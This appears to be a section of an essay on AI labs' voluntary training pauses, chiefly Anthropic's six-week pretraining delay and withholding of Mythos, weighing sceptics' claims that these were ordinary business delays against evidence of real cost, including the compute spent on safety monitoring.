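Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a training pause chosen in advance. Amodei said there had been no incident, and no credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic went further than its February policy seems to require by delaying training while Google and OpenAI were close behind or level. Perhaps its leaders thought the danger was greater than assumed in the policy. They may also have expected to lose less from the delay than they would in the simple game, because Anthropic could keep selling its current models and move its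 researchers to useful safety work.

Anthropic's withholding of Mythos was only partly voluntary. The company decided to withhold the model before the government intervened, but the later export controls would have kept it off the market for some weeks anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a similar observation about Anthropic's record, that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and at other times is forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

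### Were these ordinary delays?

Sceptics think the companies have given normal interruptions a flattering name. Technology companies often postpone products, and Siegler lists several cynical explanations for the summer pauses. The companies might have wanted to keep out competitors or limit their spending before selling shares, or they might have run out of computing power. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway.

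Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus on 26 October that it would delay pretraining "for more than a month", so the announcement of 30 November was not new. Anthropic also released its latest versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

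But the prospectus also helps Anthropic's case. A company can face legal action for misleading investors, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. It is less clear what investors thought the delay would cost. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors saw the delay as harmless.

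The companies reply that a few weeks matter a great deal when competitors are so close. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is more believable given OpenAI's figure that its monitoring systems use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity they monitor. If that applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and if each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months of progress, the monitoring would set the company back by almost four weeks. The true delay is smaller because monitoring covers only part of the work. But the safeguards that remain after a pause could easily delay a company as much as the pause did.

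A pause can hurt the company and still do little for safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it ought to stop the car. He mainly criticises the 14-day wait before a new model can help develop its successors. If dangerous AI were six generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six such waits would delay it by only 84 days.

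Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If it extends the delay while Google continues to release better models, the claim that this is an ordinary delay will be harder to believe. If training starts on time, embedded evaluators could at least confirm when it began and whether the security work was finished.
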